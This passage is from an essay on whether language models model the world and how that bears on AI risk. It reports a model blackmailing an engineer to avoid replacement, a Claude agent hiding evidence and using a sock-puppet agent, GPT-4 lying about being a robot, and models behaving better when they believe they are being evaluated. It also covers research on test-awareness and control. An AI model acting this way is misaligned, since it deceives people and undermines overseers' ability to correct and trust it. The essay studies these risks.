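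To meet the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to the later stage of training, in which people rate a chatbot's answers. If raters prefer accurate answers, training preserves the internal states that help produce them. Because accuracy depends on the world, those states acquire the function of carrying information about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough by itself in a domain with strict rules, such as a board game.

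They conclude that a model needs neither a camera nor a body to represent the world, and that having them would not be enough. To support this, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would know how a coconut looks and feels. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but the network, like a language model, would still learn from other people's contact with things and would never have dealt with a coconut itself.

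One objection is that text is too loosely connected to the world. Williams notes that people constantly talk about things that are absent, imaginary or false, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. This counts against a simple link between a word and a thing. But a model can use the whole context, which often shows whether a writer is describing a beach or telling a story. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a language model depends on people's reports for everything, which no animal does.

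The argument is weaker where it relies on raters. A rater who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will prefer the wrong answer, and training will strengthen whatever produced it. The function that training selects for may then be to satisfy raters. Williams sides with Coelho Mollo and Millière, arguing that raters mark answers down for being false, so truth is among the causes of what the model learns. This is reasonable for questions that raters can check, and would be even more convincing for training in which a program tests the answers, for example by running the model's code.

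Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a summary of the paper, asked how a language model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, since engineers also tune the controller's internal states until it behaves successfully. The best reply is probably that the controller represents things too, as Bechtel said of Watt's governor. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this because they do not claim that a system with representations has a mind or understands anything. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) makes the more basic objection that the two conditions describe grounded states without explaining what grounds them.

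### Sceptics about the whole vocabulary

Some philosophers deny that basic cognition involves representations. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that at this level an organism copes with its surroundings through a continuous loop of sensing and moving, and that its internal states vary with things outside it without being true or false of them. They call explaining the step from such states to ones with content the "hard problem of content". On this view Allen represents nothing, and a probe that reads D5 shows only that the model's internal states vary with D5.

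This suits Allen better than Othello-GPT. Allen was in constant contact with the furniture, so that contact can explain its behaviour. Othello-GPT has no board to sense, so an enactivist can cite little except its internal states to explain why it predicts legal moves. Hutto and Myin could accept that those states cause the predictions and still deny that they have content, but the disagreement would then no longer be about how the network works.

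Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how any physical system first comes to have representations. Wu distinguishes statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data, from a more demanding kind of representation. This kind is directed at a particular thing, the system uses it in a way that depends on what it is about, and the system itself can register that the representation is wrong.

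There is a good case that D5 has the first two marks, especially since the edits worked on impossible boards. Whether it has the third is doubtful. In one case that Li and colleagues examined, a later layer changed an edited disc back, which looks like error correction. But the layer may have just recomputed the square from the moves, without detecting any conflict. Allen had no way to detect that an echo was false.

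Wu cites language models' failures on problems whose familiar wording doesn't match their logical structure, but does not claim that these failures prove the models lack the demanding kind of representation. The studies date from 2023 and 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, although the best ones still sometimes give the familiar answer to an altered puzzle.

More broadly, Wu claims that existing theories can't explain the origin of representation without assuming that representation already exists. A theory based on selection, for example, starts with a system that already uses its states as guides. Othello-GPT suggests how representation could arise without that assumption. It began with random weights, and training adjusted the layers that compute the board together with the layers that use it, so neither had to exist first. Wu could reply that this describes a physical change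 but doesn't explain why the result counts as a representation. But biologists could recognise living things long before they had any account of how life began, and we may likewise be able to recognise representations before we can explain their origin.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, accept that networks can have world models but deny that this amounts to understanding. They borrow a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter, in which a vast arrangement of dominoes tests whether a number is prime. Someone feeds in 641, and one domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino can provide one explanation, which is that none of that domino's neighbours fell. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, but that fact isn't recorded in any of the dominoes.

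They make a similar point about proofs. Following Henri Poincaré, they distinguish checking that each step is valid from seeing why the steps come in that order. A proof checker that accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would only have checked that the steps were valid. Similarly, a network could track every disc in Othello without any grasp of why players want the corners.

One could reply that a world model might include more abstract states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if any abstraction can be added after the fact, no evidence could count against the theory. This is a fair warning, but it applies only to states added afterwards. Researchers could say in advance that a network trained on the dominoes will have a state for "prime", look for it, and flip it to see whether the network then predicts that the domino will fall. Gupta and Pruthi's examples show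 that a model of objects is not enough for understanding, but they don't show that every world model would fall short. They explicitly leave open that AI systems may come to understand.

### What experiments could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts that researchers can test. They can find out whether Othello-GPT makes illegal moves because its internal board has squares wrong, whether a language model relies on which city is the capital or on which words occur together, and whether the map in Llama-2 contains more information than word counts do. Each test could produce evidence against the view that these models have representations.

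Other disagreements can't be settled by experiment. Suppose that training on human ratings leaves one of a model's internal states unchanged. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, the state may have been about words before this training and about the world after it, although no probe or edit could detect a difference. For this sort of reason, some philosophers say that what a state represents should depend on what the system now uses it for, not on its history. Similarly, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds that some researchers use "world model" for whatever helps a system interpret its present situation, and others for whatever lets it predict what comes next. Othello-GPT's board is a world model in the first sense but perhaps not in the second, and more experiments on D5 won't settle which sense to prefer.

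Brooks's remark about the observer also has a factual reading and a philosophical one. He may have meant that people see structure that isn't in the machine, which was true of Herbert but is false of Othello-GPT. An observer does choose what to look for, since Harding lets researchers specify the task and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require a description that people can understand. But that choice can't make the search succeed, since linear probes did poorly on Othello-GPT when researchers looked for black and white discs, and well when they looked for "mine" and "yours".

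Brooks may instead have meant that the structure is real but represents something only because an observer interprets it that way. No edit to D5 could refute that claim. But the claim would apply equally to Shakey's list of boxes and a rat's place cells, so it would give an engineer no reason to build a robot without such structures.

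## Does doubt about language models' understanding justify less worry about AI?

People who doubt that language models understand anything often conclude that we have less to fear from AI. Set out in full, their reasoning runs like this:

- Language models have no world model.
- Without a world model, a system cannot carry out long plans.
- Only a system that can carry out long plans could cause a catastrophe.
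- So the fear that language models will cause a catastrophe is misplaced.

The best-known sceptics seldom state all four lines. Most rely on one or two and add other arguments, some of which would still hold even if language models understood a great deal.

### Brooks's record

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (2015), Brooks argued that when a machine performs a task, people wrongly assume it has the competence a person would have. If someone describes a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, we can safely assume they know where the baby is and how to pick it up. An image-labelling network of the time could produce that caption but could not guide a robot's hand to the baby, and it might have given the same caption to a grotesque collage of baby parts. Brooks concluded that fears of AI conquering people were "not even remotely well grounded" and compared them to seeing a more efficient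 car engine and expecting warp drive.

Two years later, in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), Brooks complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become, how quickly, and what it would do to jobs. The seven mistakes included mistaking performance for competence and picturing a superintelligent machine arriving in a world otherwise like today's. He expected such machines to develop gradually, if at all, which would give people time to adapt.

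On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, and he has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he judged that they had held up well and that he had, if anything, been too optimistic. For example, he had predicted that no robot able to carry a parcel from a van to inside a front door would be in use before 2028. In a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he already counted this as correct because nobody had given a plausible demonstration. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), he argued that forecasters go wrong because they confuse different time scales for developing and deploying a technology.

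This record is good evidence about robots and about how slowly new machines spread, but weaker evidence about language models. Brooks had predicted that something big would follow deep learning in 2023 or later, but he admits he had no idea what it would be. In January 2026 he wrote that language models have learned "not facts about the world" but which word is likely to come next. By the end of that year, Claude had done much of the work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct. A program can also do harm over the internet without having to move through the physical world as a robot does.

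### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun's position is closest to the argument above. He holds that planning requires a system to predict the results of its actions, and that language models cannot do this reliably. He also gives one of the lowest estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put it below 1 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists him at 0, Hinton at about 50 per cent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100, and calls all such figures guesses. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun dismissed the idea of AI ruling over people as science fiction.

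In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine that never had to compete for survival would have no such urge. This argument doesn't depend on what language models understand. The usual reply is that a machine might resist its owners without wanting to dominate them. A robot can't fetch coffee once somebody has switched it off, and staying switched on helps with almost any other errand too. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals.

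LeCun's doubts about language models offer no reassurance about the systems he wants to build, since he means to give those systems the world model that language models lack. He therefore proposes a separate safeguard. In his 2022 plan, a system predicts the results of various actions and chooses the sequence with the lowest cost. The designers fix part of that cost permanently, and learning cannot change it. LeCun later called the fixed safety terms guardrails. In simplified form, the system minimises

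total cost = task cost + guardrail cost

where both costs depend on what the system predicts will happen.

Suppose a robot has to carry a hot pan across a kitchen. The short way takes 20 seconds and passes behind a child, and the long way takes 35. The robot chooses the plan with the lowest score, which is the time in seconds plus a guardrail penalty of 1,000 for any plan in which it expects to hit someone. If the robot predicts that the child will step back into its path, the short way scores 1,020 and it goes the long way. If it fails to predict this, the short way scores 20, and the robot takes it despite the guardrail.

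A guardrail of this kind is better than hoping that training has made a chatbot careful, because the designers can inspect the rule. But it works only for harms that the designers thought of and the system can foresee. If learned world models are as patchy as the map of Manhattan that Vafa and colleagues drew from their network's routes, LeCun's guardrail will miss harms that those models fail to predict.

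### Do the premises hold?

The claim that language models have no world model at all is no longer plausible. Othello-GPT uses an internal board to predict moves, and replacing Claude's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changes the number of legs it gives. These world models are incomplete, however, and sceptics can still argue that they are too incomplete to support long plans.

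The theorem of Richens and colleagues supports part of the next step, because an agent that reliably achieves long and varied goals must encode a world model. But this creates a difficulty for the sceptic. If long projects require a world model, then a system that completes them must have one. The Riemann proof was a project of this kind, and a sceptic can respond to it in three ways:

- Claude has a good enough world model, at least of mathematics. Then the first premise is false.
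- Long projects don't require a world model. Then the second premise is false.
- Levent Alpöge, who guided Claude, supplied the plan. Then a person and a system that cannot plan can do together what neither could do alone, and that person might be a criminal.

The last response is the most reasonable, but it leads to the weakest premise, that only a planner could cause a catastrophe. The 1918 influenza virus killed tens of millions of people without a plan or a model of anything. A sceptic could narrow the premise to say that only a planner could take power from people trying to keep it. This is much more plausible, since those people would keep changing their defences. But the conclusion would then cover only a takeover by AI, not an AI system that helps someone release a virus.

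The argument also draws a conclusion about AI in general from the limitations of today's language models. One of the experts Field surveyed thought the biggest misconception in the debate was that people who warn of catastrophe are "talking exclusively about LLMs", or large language models. Several companies, including LeCun's own, are now trying to build systems with better world models. A sceptic with a low opinion of language models has less reason to treat their limitations as evidence about later systems.

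### Machines that people trust too much

Doubt about understanding can also be a reason for more worry. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom as another form of hype, because promises and fears of a godlike machine both make the product seem more powerful than it is. They worry instead about what companies and governments do with systems that don't work as advertised. An employer may use a chatbot as an excuse to cut staff, then give the remaining workers the worse job of correcting its mistakes. A public office may offer a chatbot to people who need a doctor, a teacher or a lawyer.

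Brooks has similar complaints. He mentions lawyers and judges whose documents cited precedents that a language model had invented. When he asked ChatGPT how to adapt a program to a new Apple chip, it gave him detailed instructions that used functions with plausible names, none of which existed. He expects useful products to come from companies that "box in" the model with other mechanisms that limit what it can say and do.

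Brooks's scorecard also includes an example of a brittle system on public roads. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human employee that this is safe. The taxis passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and so many sent requests at once that the staff fell behind and stationary taxis blocked busy junctions. He asks what would happen after an earthquake, when the phone network that connects the cars to the staff might fail too.

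The harm came from people relying on these systems in conditions the systems could not handle, and did not depend on the systems wanting anything. Such harm grows as more people rely on a system. Extinction is a different kind of harm, and evidence that chatbots invent legal cases does not show that it is wrong to worry about both.

### Capability, power and control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think people exaggerate the danger of superintelligence, but their argument is about power rather than what language models fail to understand. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that a capable system becomes dangerous only if it also acquires power. They think people can prevent this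 even if they cannot make the system's aims match their own.

Their methods come mostly from ordinary engineering. A company can give a program only the access it needs, install a circuit breaker that stops it when it passes a set limit, make its actions reversible, and try it on unimportant tasks first. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might run red lights or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

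The example shows how owners catch a system that misbehaves openly, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch one that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions on a disastrous scale, a "speculative" risk. They mean that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero and could find out more by research. They compare this to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until astronomers measured its path better. Their claim is more cautious than LeCun's, although people often group the two together.

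Much then depends on whether companies and governments will keep power away from AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to help, because a poorly controlled system makes too many costly mistakes. But they exclude military AI from their analysis and concede that businesses will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks without supervision. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster change, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that the speed of progress is strictly limited, and that control without alignment is enough. None of these disagreements is about whether language models understand, so someone who thought the models had an excellent model of the world could take either side.

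Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about job losses in particular occupations, inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. These worries affect policy, because measures against one danger can make another worse. If a government allowed only a few companies to have the most capable models, a superintelligence might be easier to contain, but those companies would gain a great deal of power over everyone else.

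### Sceptics who still fear grave harm

Gary Marcus doubts that language models have proper world models, yet he signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That May, he asked the US Senate for a new agency to oversee AI. He sees no contradiction, and argued in his essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) that mediocre, unreliable AI could do great damage if enough people used it and connected it to enough other things. Like Narayanan and Kapoor after him, he thought the power people give AI matters more than its intelligence, but he was much less confident than they were that people would withhold that power.

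In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport argues that superintelligence will never arrive, but that companies' belief in it leads them to pursue it through reckless experiments that do harm. He therefore wants somebody to intervene. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes a middle position, advising policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks but to recognise that safeguards will become necessary as AI approaches human intelligence.

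Some people who fear superintelligence also assume that the danger depends on whether language models understand. In an essay for Big Think, the technologist Louis Rosenberg warned that the phrase "stochastic parrot" gives the public a false sense of security. He cited the experiments with Othello and with maps as evidence that language models form world models. His conclusion is partly right, though he wrongly said that the Othello network, which learned from lists of moves, learned from text about the rules. But if Marcus is right, the public should not feel secure even if language models are stochastic parrots. Rosenberg makes the case for caution depend unnecessarily on a dispute about what happens inside networks.

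### Competence without understanding

Herbert, the can-collecting robot, seemed to have a purpose, but nothing in its program represented the goal of collecting cans. If it had taken someone's half-finished drink, that person would still have lost it. Similarly, if an AI system finds a real way into a hospital's computers, the hospital has a problem whether or not the system understands what it has found.

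Language models have become very good at finding such flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test, they found under 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners a model called Mythos to search important software for flaws before attackers do.

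Repairs have not kept up with findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By early November, Anthropic had publicly listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 of them, about 0.6 per cent, as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since the start of September.

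These figures exaggerate the backlog. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the list covers only open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products. Some findings are duplicates or mistakes. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Much of the delay also comes before repair begins. As of October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. Still, the machines find possible flaws faster than people can check them, let alone repair the software.

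AI can write repairs too, but less reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to repair six serious flaws. The models seldom succeeded completely. They often closed some of the routes an attacker could take but left others open, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Sceptics could fairly call this a failure of understanding. Newer models may do better, but until they do, this failure hurts defenders more than attackers.

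A defender has to close every route, whereas an attacker needs only one and can usually tell whether an attempt has worked. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of thirty attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

Brittleness is a poor reason to feel safe from misuse. A tool that fails nine times out of ten would be useless for running a power station but quite good for breaking into one, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works.

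Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), they write that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt a new technology, so their argument about slow adoption does not apply here. They rely instead on the balance between attack and defence. For years, automated tools have been better than people at finding certain flaws, and defenders gained the advantage because they used the same tools on their own systems first. They want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids do this now, since freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

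So far the evidence does not show that the flaws on Anthropic's list have helped attackers more than defenders. By November VulnCheck had traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. But the defenders' advantage depends on having people with time to fix the flaws, and the small number of fixes suggests that many open-source projects don't have enough such people.

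### What surveys of experts show

If doubt about language models' understanding led people to worry less about AI, surveys should find less worry among people who have that doubt. Field's survey is a useful start, though it did not ask whether language models understand anything or have world models. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

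The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People in the first tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always turn it off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Across the whole sample, 37 per cent agreed that future AI will be a tool without its own goals, and 43 per cent that people overstate catastrophic risks. Yet 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, a majority that must include many of those who thought the risks overstated.

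The clusters differ on goals and control. A person could think that a system understands a great deal but has no goals, and one respondent wrote almost exactly this about current language models.

The statement closest to this question was that existing machine-learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

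| Average agreement (1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The group that expected most from existing methods was also the most worried, which fits the sceptical argument but is weak evidence for it. All nine averages for the safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field did the study. Someone can also believe that existing methods will lead to AGI without believing that any present model understands what it writes.

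Field suggests instead that experts disagree because many of them have never encountered the arguments for concern. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to say that others overstate the risks. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. When Field gave participants a short text about AI that included some arguments for concern, their opinions hardly changed.

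Larger surveys give a better idea of how common the worry is. Field cites a survey of thousands of researchers by the group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40 per cent saw more than a one in ten chance of catastrophic outcomes. The 2022 survey of language researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues asked about both understanding and catastrophe. About half thought that a text-only model could in principle understand language, and 36 per cent thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as a nuclear war. These totals don't show whether the two beliefs are linked, because the 36 per cent could all be among those who thought a text-only model could understand language, or all among those who did not.

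## What dangers and safeguards follow if language models do model the world?

Sceptics argue that language models are fairly safe because they have no world model. Others think that the models do have one and that this makes them dangerous. A system that models the world can predict the results of its actions, so it can plan. If it also models people, it can predict what they will believe, which helps it mislead them. If it models its own situation too, it may be able to tell who is checking on it and when.

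In a test that OpenAI reported in 2023, GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, argues that this lie required a model of the worker's mind, because GPT-4 had to predict that the truth would discourage the worker from helping. But excuses are common in text, so GPT-4 might have produced a good one without modeling what this worker believed.

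A case from 2026 is harder to explain that way. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, the safety researcher Paul Christiano described a test of a Claude agent by the UK AI Security Institute. In *'Sock puppets'*, the journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reports that the agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When the person who maintained the code obstructed it, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and supported its request. Such a deception works only if it fits what the maintainer already knows, so this case is better evidence that the agent was tracking someone else's beliefs. However, a single incident does not show how often agents behave this way.

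### Hinton's two subgoals

Geoffrey Hinton explained his fears about AI in a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He argued that an AI agent has to be able to set itself subgoals, much as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Gaining more power and staying switched on help with almost any task, so Hinton expects capable agents to work out both subgoals even if nobody gives them an instinct for survival.

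The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, asked Hinton about LeCun's objection that current systems have no world model and cannot plan. Hinton replied that they were getting better at both and were already very good at persuading people. His most worrying example was a language model that tried to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off. Anthropic had staged this as a test with a fictional engineer, and had left the model few options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement. The test shows that a model can come up with this strategy, but not that it would do so in ordinary use. Hinton put the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years at about 20 per cent, but called all such numbers gut feelings.

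In the abstract of his MIT CSAIL talk *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton calls the view that language models are just stochastic parrots a "crazy idea" and discusses it among the reasons the public is not more scared. But his argument about subgoals doesn't depend on whether the models understand anything, because an agent needs only a goal and good enough predictions to form subgoals.

Gary Marcus replied to Hinton in 2026 that researchers are creating "interactive fiction", not beings (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). This is a good objection to claims about consciousness, but it gives little reason to feel safe, because a model that is only playing a blackmailer can still send threats if it has access to an email account.

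### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. This is the main claim of their book, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, avoids the question of understanding by defining intelligence as the work of predicting what will happen and steering towards a chosen outcome. The chess program Stockfish, for example, steers games towards checkmate better than any person, whether or not anyone would say that it understands chess.

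There is a good way to score predictions, which is to take the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what actually happened. Suppose the sky is blue on 80 per cent of days and grey on the rest, and a system gives blue a probability of q every day. Its average score is

0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q)

If an event happens 80% of the time and a system gives it probability q, the system's average score, using natural logarithms, is −0.50 if q is 0.8, −0.69 if q is 0.5, and −0.93 if q is 0.99. The system does best by giving the true frequency, and developers train language models with essentially this score. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that good predictors with the same information will tend to agree, because there is only one reality to check them against.

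Steering has no such standard. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which roughly implies that an agent that pursues outcomes efficiently will act as if it had beliefs and preferences, and chose the action with the highest

sum of (probability of each outcome × how much the agent values it)

Evidence can correct a system's probabilities but not its values. Suppose two systems control a dam, and both predict that opening the gate will save a power station and flood a village. One opens the gate and the other keeps it shut because they value the village differently, so more data about the water would not make them agree.

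We therefore can't infer what a system will try to do from the fact alone that it has a world model. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which shows how to recover an agent's world model by giving the agent many different goals, all of which the same model has to serve. Evidence that Claude has a world model is not evidence that it wants power or wants to help. Hinton made the same distinction in Toronto, where he said that being intelligent and wanting what we want are "two very different things".

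A better world model makes a system more effective at whatever it pursues, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares are worried. More data and computing power tend to fix errors in prediction, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no simple score for good aims that a system couldn't game. Developers now rely partly on people's ratings of a model's answers, and as Hinton pointed out, a system can learn to give answers that people like without acquiring the goals its developers intended.

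Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their definition of intelligence by including steering in it. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without driving the car. The objection is a fair warning against inferring danger from good predictions alone. But it doesn't address systems that do steer, and companies are building such systems, called agents, because customers want things done.

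Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on the disputed claim that an AI system's world model would let it predict well in situations unlike any in its training data, which it would face if it tried to take power. Success on familiar data doesn't guarantee this. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted orbits almost perfectly but did poorly at predicting the force behind them. If current models are patchy in the same way, an attempt to take over would probably fail. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they are writing about later and better systems.

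### Do models know when people are testing them?

Safety researchers call a system situationally aware if it has information about what it is and its circumstances. One part of this awareness, which they have studied especially closely, is the ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability might behave well only during tests.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each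 of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

The models may recognise tests partly from surface features. All of them tended to judge conversations written by Claude as more like real use, whatever the topic, and which model had written a transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real conversations. The researchers also asked the models directly whether a conversation was a test, so the results show that models can recognise tests, but not that they do so unprompted or act on that recognition.

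Researchers can use probes to look for signs that a model detects a test, without having to ask it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They compared the activations for 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator, and averaged the differences to get a direction. At the best layer, this direction separated ordinary conversations from the questions in an honesty test with a score above 0.7 in every model, better than a random direction did. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies made no mention of being tested.

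When the researchers pushed the activations of four of these models towards the "evaluator" side, the models more often mentioned being tested. But the probe barely helped predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test when its activations were left unchanged. The conversations and test questions also differed in topic and style, so the probe may partly have detected those differences.

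*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) distinguishes the information inside a model from the answers it gives. After the researchers reworded the prompts, a model could no longer identify which were tests, but a probe could still tell them apart with a score of at least 0.98. Pushing the activations of an 8-billion-weight model also changed how often it complied with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. The model became less safe when pushed towards "test" and safer when pushed towards "real use", the reverse of what we would expect if it behaved well only during tests.

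These pushes are hard to interpret. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a direction for "this is a test" may overlap with one that makes the model refuse requests. A push could then change the model's behaviour directly, without changing what it represents about being tested. The same paper describes a result that is easier to interpret, from a model that Hua and colleagues had trained to behave differently in tests. A push made that model act as if it were in real use, even though the prompt indicated a test.

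Some evidence suggests that models act on such information without being pushed to. Wright describes a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research in which models found a fake memo saying they were still under evaluation. Several went along with the evaluators' aims more often during the evaluation than after it. Because the models got this information from the memo, the experiment shows what a model may do once it believes it is being tested, but doesn't show that it can recognize a test by itself.

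Some evaluators already treat models' ability to recognize tests as a serious problem. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. A model could also mistake a real task for a simulation and do harm because it expected no consequences.

Models also have some information about their own tendencies. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that models which make risky decisions or write insecure code can describe these habits without being trained to. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that models represent their future behaviour separately from behaviour already in the text. If so, a monitor might detect a bad decision before the model acts on it.

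### Reading what a model believes

If a model might mislead its overseers, they would like to read its beliefs from its activations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, explains why this is difficult. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera, and the system predicts what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the picture will look fine, but the system may contain information that the diamond is gone.

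One approach is to train a second network, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the system's internal activity. People can supply the right answers only for cases they can check, and in those cases a reporter that translates what the system represents about the diamond does no better than one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, and people can't supply the right answers for training in those cases.

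Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that needs no right answers. They gave a model pairs of statements, one the negation of the other, and fitted a probe that assigns each statement a probability. If p is the probability for a statement and p′ the probability for its negation, fitting the probe reduces

(p + p′ − 1)² + (the smaller of p and p′)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes a probe for giving 0.5 to every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 produce an error of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 produce an error of 0.25.

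In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that properties other than truth also behave this way. If most people believe a statement, they usually don't believe its negation, so a probe for common belief could have just as small an error. Such a probe would leave the diamond problem unsolved, because it would track what people watching the camera would believe. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried probes fitted to statements labelled true or false, and found that these could fail even on the same statements with "not" added. They considered it an open empirical question whether language models have beliefs.

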